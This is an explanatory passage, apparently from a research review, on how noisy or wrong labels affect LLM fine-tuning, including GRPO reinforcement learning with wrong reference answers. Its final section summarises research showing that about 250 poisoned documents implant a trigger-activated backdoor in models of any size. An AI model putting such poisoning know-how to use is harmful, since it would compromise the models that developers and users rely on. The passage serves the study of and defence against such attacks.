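The sentiment experiments in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also cover higher noise rates and a third model, Llama-2. Each model trained on 10,000 Yelp reviews for three epochs and was then tested on 1,000 correctly labelled reviews.

| Model | Parameters | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
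| Qwen2 | 500 million | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

At 40% noise, GPT-2 lost 15.8 points, Qwen2 36.7 and Llama-2 9.0. Qwen2, the middle-sized model, lost the most, so the losses don't follow a simple trend with size. Llama-2 also scored higher with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, which suggests that chance had a large influence.

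Three more Llama-2 runs at 40% noise, each with a different random seed, confirm this, with accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The first run lost no accuracy, while the last fell far below the 50% expected from guessing (a reply that is neither "positive" nor "negative" also counts as wrong). The gap between the best and worst seeds is more than twice the largest gap between models in the last column. Only Llama-2 was run with extra seeds, so it is unknown how much the other two results would vary.

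The researchers also used different tuning methods, changing all of GPT-2's weights but training Qwen2 and Llama-2 through adapters attached to compressed copies of the models. GPT-2 reached 73.9% with an adapter and 75.5% with full tuning, so the tuning method probably doesn't explain its result. The models differed in many other ways, including their pretraining data, adapter ranks and learning rates. Because their batch sizes differed, GPT-2 received about 940 updates (batch size 32), Qwen2 375 (batch size 80) and Llama-2 1,875 (batch size 16). That fivefold difference in updates could change the ranking by itself.

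GPT-2's accuracy of 75.5% comes from flipping labels selected for their influence on training, while random flips left it at 82.3%. The two-class rule for random flips does not apply to errors selected in this way.

The ranking also changes with the task. In question answering, the researchers replaced some correct answers with answers to other questions. In translation, they replaced some target sentences with unrelated ones. The table gives scores with clean data and with 40% of the targets replaced. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

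| Task | GPT-2 | Qwen2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (F1) | 35.5 → 31.6 | 68.0 → 49.7 | 85.7 → 73.9 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 5.1 → 1.8 | 44.8 → 42.7 | 52.0 → 50.4 |

GPT-2 lost the least in question answering, where it was already poor without noise. It lost the most in translation, even though its clean score there was close to zero. Llama-2 scored 52.2 in question answering at 30% noise, much lower than at 40%, which again suggests unstable training rather than a steady effect of noise.

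*RobustFT* (2024), which introduces a method for cleaning fine-tuning data, compares Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion. It concludes that larger models are not inherently more robust, and that smaller ones gain more from cleaning. The largest model again comes from a different family. The weak-to-strong experiments vary size within one family, but they concern systematic errors.

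Some studies compare models of different sizes by putting wrong labels in the prompt instead of the training data. The model sees a few labelled examples and then classifies a new input, without any change to its weights. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) tested five GPT-style models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3, and found that sensitivity to the labels generally rose with size, levelling off after about 6 billion parameters. This sensitivity is partly a strength, since a model that ignores the labels in its prompt can't learn a new task from them. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) analyses simplified mathematical models of the same situation. In these, the larger model is less robust only if there is noise in both pretraining and the prompt. Otherwise, size makes no difference to robustness.

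### Reinforcement learning with wrong reference answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes a group of solutions to each problem. A program gives a reward of 1 to every solution whose final answer matches the reference answer, and 0 to the rest. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then calculates for each solution

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

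and makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15 but the reference answer is 12. If two of eight solutions arrive at 12, each of the two has an advantage of 1.7, and training pushes the model towards the mistake. If none does, all the rewards and advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference answer active if the model sometimes produces it and inactive if it never does. Supervised training has no inactive labels, because every wrong label contributes to the loss.

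In 2025, two groups reported that this kind of training tolerates a lot of noise. Shao and colleagues trained a model on references that were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, came within 5% of the accuracy of the same model trained on correct ones. Lv and colleagues found large improvements with up to 40% of rewards flipped at random.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) then examined Shao and colleagues' dataset, whose reference answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had been marked wrong by an automatic checker. In a random sample of 20, eight were right. For some problems, the original dataset listed only one of several valid answers. For others, the checker had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer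 to each problem, and a symbolic checker and a second model to compare these with the supposedly wrong references. They removed 16.4% of the examples. They then checked a final sample of 100 by hand and found no errors in the second model's judgements.

After training on the cleaned set of wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct references. It also scored 10.0 points lower on problems from AIME and 8.5 points lower on problems from AMC, both American mathematics competitions. The claim that wrong references work nearly as well as correct ones therefore depended on correct answers being mixed in with the wrong ones.

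The results partly support the weaker claim that training on wrong answers can improve a model at all. The model trained only on wrong references did better than the untrained one when each had a single attempt per problem. But with several attempts, it solved fewer problems, by up to 6.1 points. It also did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The improvement probably comes from tidier, more consistent answers, not better reasoning.

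"Destructive" describes heavy noise better than light noise, because accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. With 50% wrong, Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO, including one that corrects rewards using the true noise rate. None was consistently better than ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data.

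Random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 were worse references than the model's own mistakes, and training on them left its accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before. This is surprising, because a model should rarely produce a particular random number. A likely reason is that the advantage formula reinforces rare matches most strongly. If one of 16 solutions matches the reference by luck, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1.0 for each matching solution when half of them match.

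Yang and colleagues compared active and inactive noise directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems, using the model's own wrong answers as active noise and strings it was unlikely to write as inactive noise. The table gives the model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8% before training.

| Wrong references | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
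| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Training with 90% active noise made the model worse than it had been at the start, whereas with 90% inactive noise, the remaining 80 correct references were enough to raise its accuracy by more than 11 points. Inactive labels must do more than waste data, which is how the researchers describe their effect. The model scored 40.5% when trained on 4,000 problems with 50% inactive noise, which left 2,000 correct references, but it scored 44.5% with only 720 correct references when the noise rate was 10%.

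Early in training, the model's answers to mislabelled problems also became more accurate, because what it learned from correct references carried over. Yang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this continues as long as

η < γG_c / (γG_c + G_n).

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and γ measures how much learning carries over from one to the other. If G_c and G_n are equal, the limit is a noise rate of 50% when γ is 1 and 33% when γ is 0.5. A larger model might have a higher γ and so tolerate more noise, but the paper does not compare γ across model sizes.

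They used this early improvement to correct labels during training. If the model's most common answer to a problem stays the same and becomes steadily more frequent, their method replaces the reference answer with it. At 50% noise, this raised Qwen3-4B's average from 35.5% to 41.9% with active errors and from 36.1% to 44.9% with inactive ones. Keeping only examples with a low loss, a common defence in image classification, cut accuracy to 18.1% with active errors. In this setting, a low loss often means the model's solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so the model could learn nothing from them.

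The same paper has one of the few comparisons of model size within a single family. The scores below are averages over the six mathematics tests, without label correction.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8% | 29.5% |
| 50% inactive noise | 36.1% | 46.8% |
| 50% active noise | 35.5% | 40.5% |

The larger model was more accurate under both kinds of noise. Its accuracy was 6.3 points lower with active errors than with inactive ones, while the difference for the smaller model was 0.6 points, so misleading references may harm larger models more. On three tests outside mathematics, however, the difference was about 8 points for both models. The experiments include no run with clean references for either model, so it is impossible to calculate how much the noise reduced accuracy. The results are also sensitive to small changes in the procedure. For Qwen3-4B with active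 noise, moving one threshold of the correction method slightly up or down lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 36.8% or 35.4%.

Another difficulty is that the active errors came from the model being trained, so the two sizes learned from different wrong answers. With human errors, both sizes would have the same references, but size could still change which errors are active, because a larger model that never makes a certain mistake would never be rewarded for it.

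Zhu and Kang tested the effect of human errors in training data on the task of turning questions into database queries. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a standard dataset for this task, and corrected errors in 372 of them. They then trained five models with between 32 and 685 billion parameters separately on the original and corrected versions. On a test set with corrected answers, all five models, including the largest, were less accurate when trained on the original version, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. But the models came from four developers and differed in design, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size.

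### When the number of bad examples matters more than the percentage

A noise rate describes random errors well because each wrong label competes with correct labels on similar inputs, but a percentage can be misleading for deliberately corrupted data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. As few as 250 malicious documents had a similar effect at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

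Extra clean text did not dilute the effect. Halving or doubling the amount for the two smaller model sizes made little difference, probably because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger and so never contradicts the malicious documents. The noise rate is tiny across the whole dataset but close to 100% among inputs with the trigger. The mislabelled wolves were a milder case of noise concentrated in one group of inputs.

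Souly and colleagues found no tendency for larger models to need fewer malicious documents, which would be expected if larger models were much more sensitive to each one. But they tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents. Since 100 were too few and 250 were enough at every model size, the number required could still differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5 without being detected.
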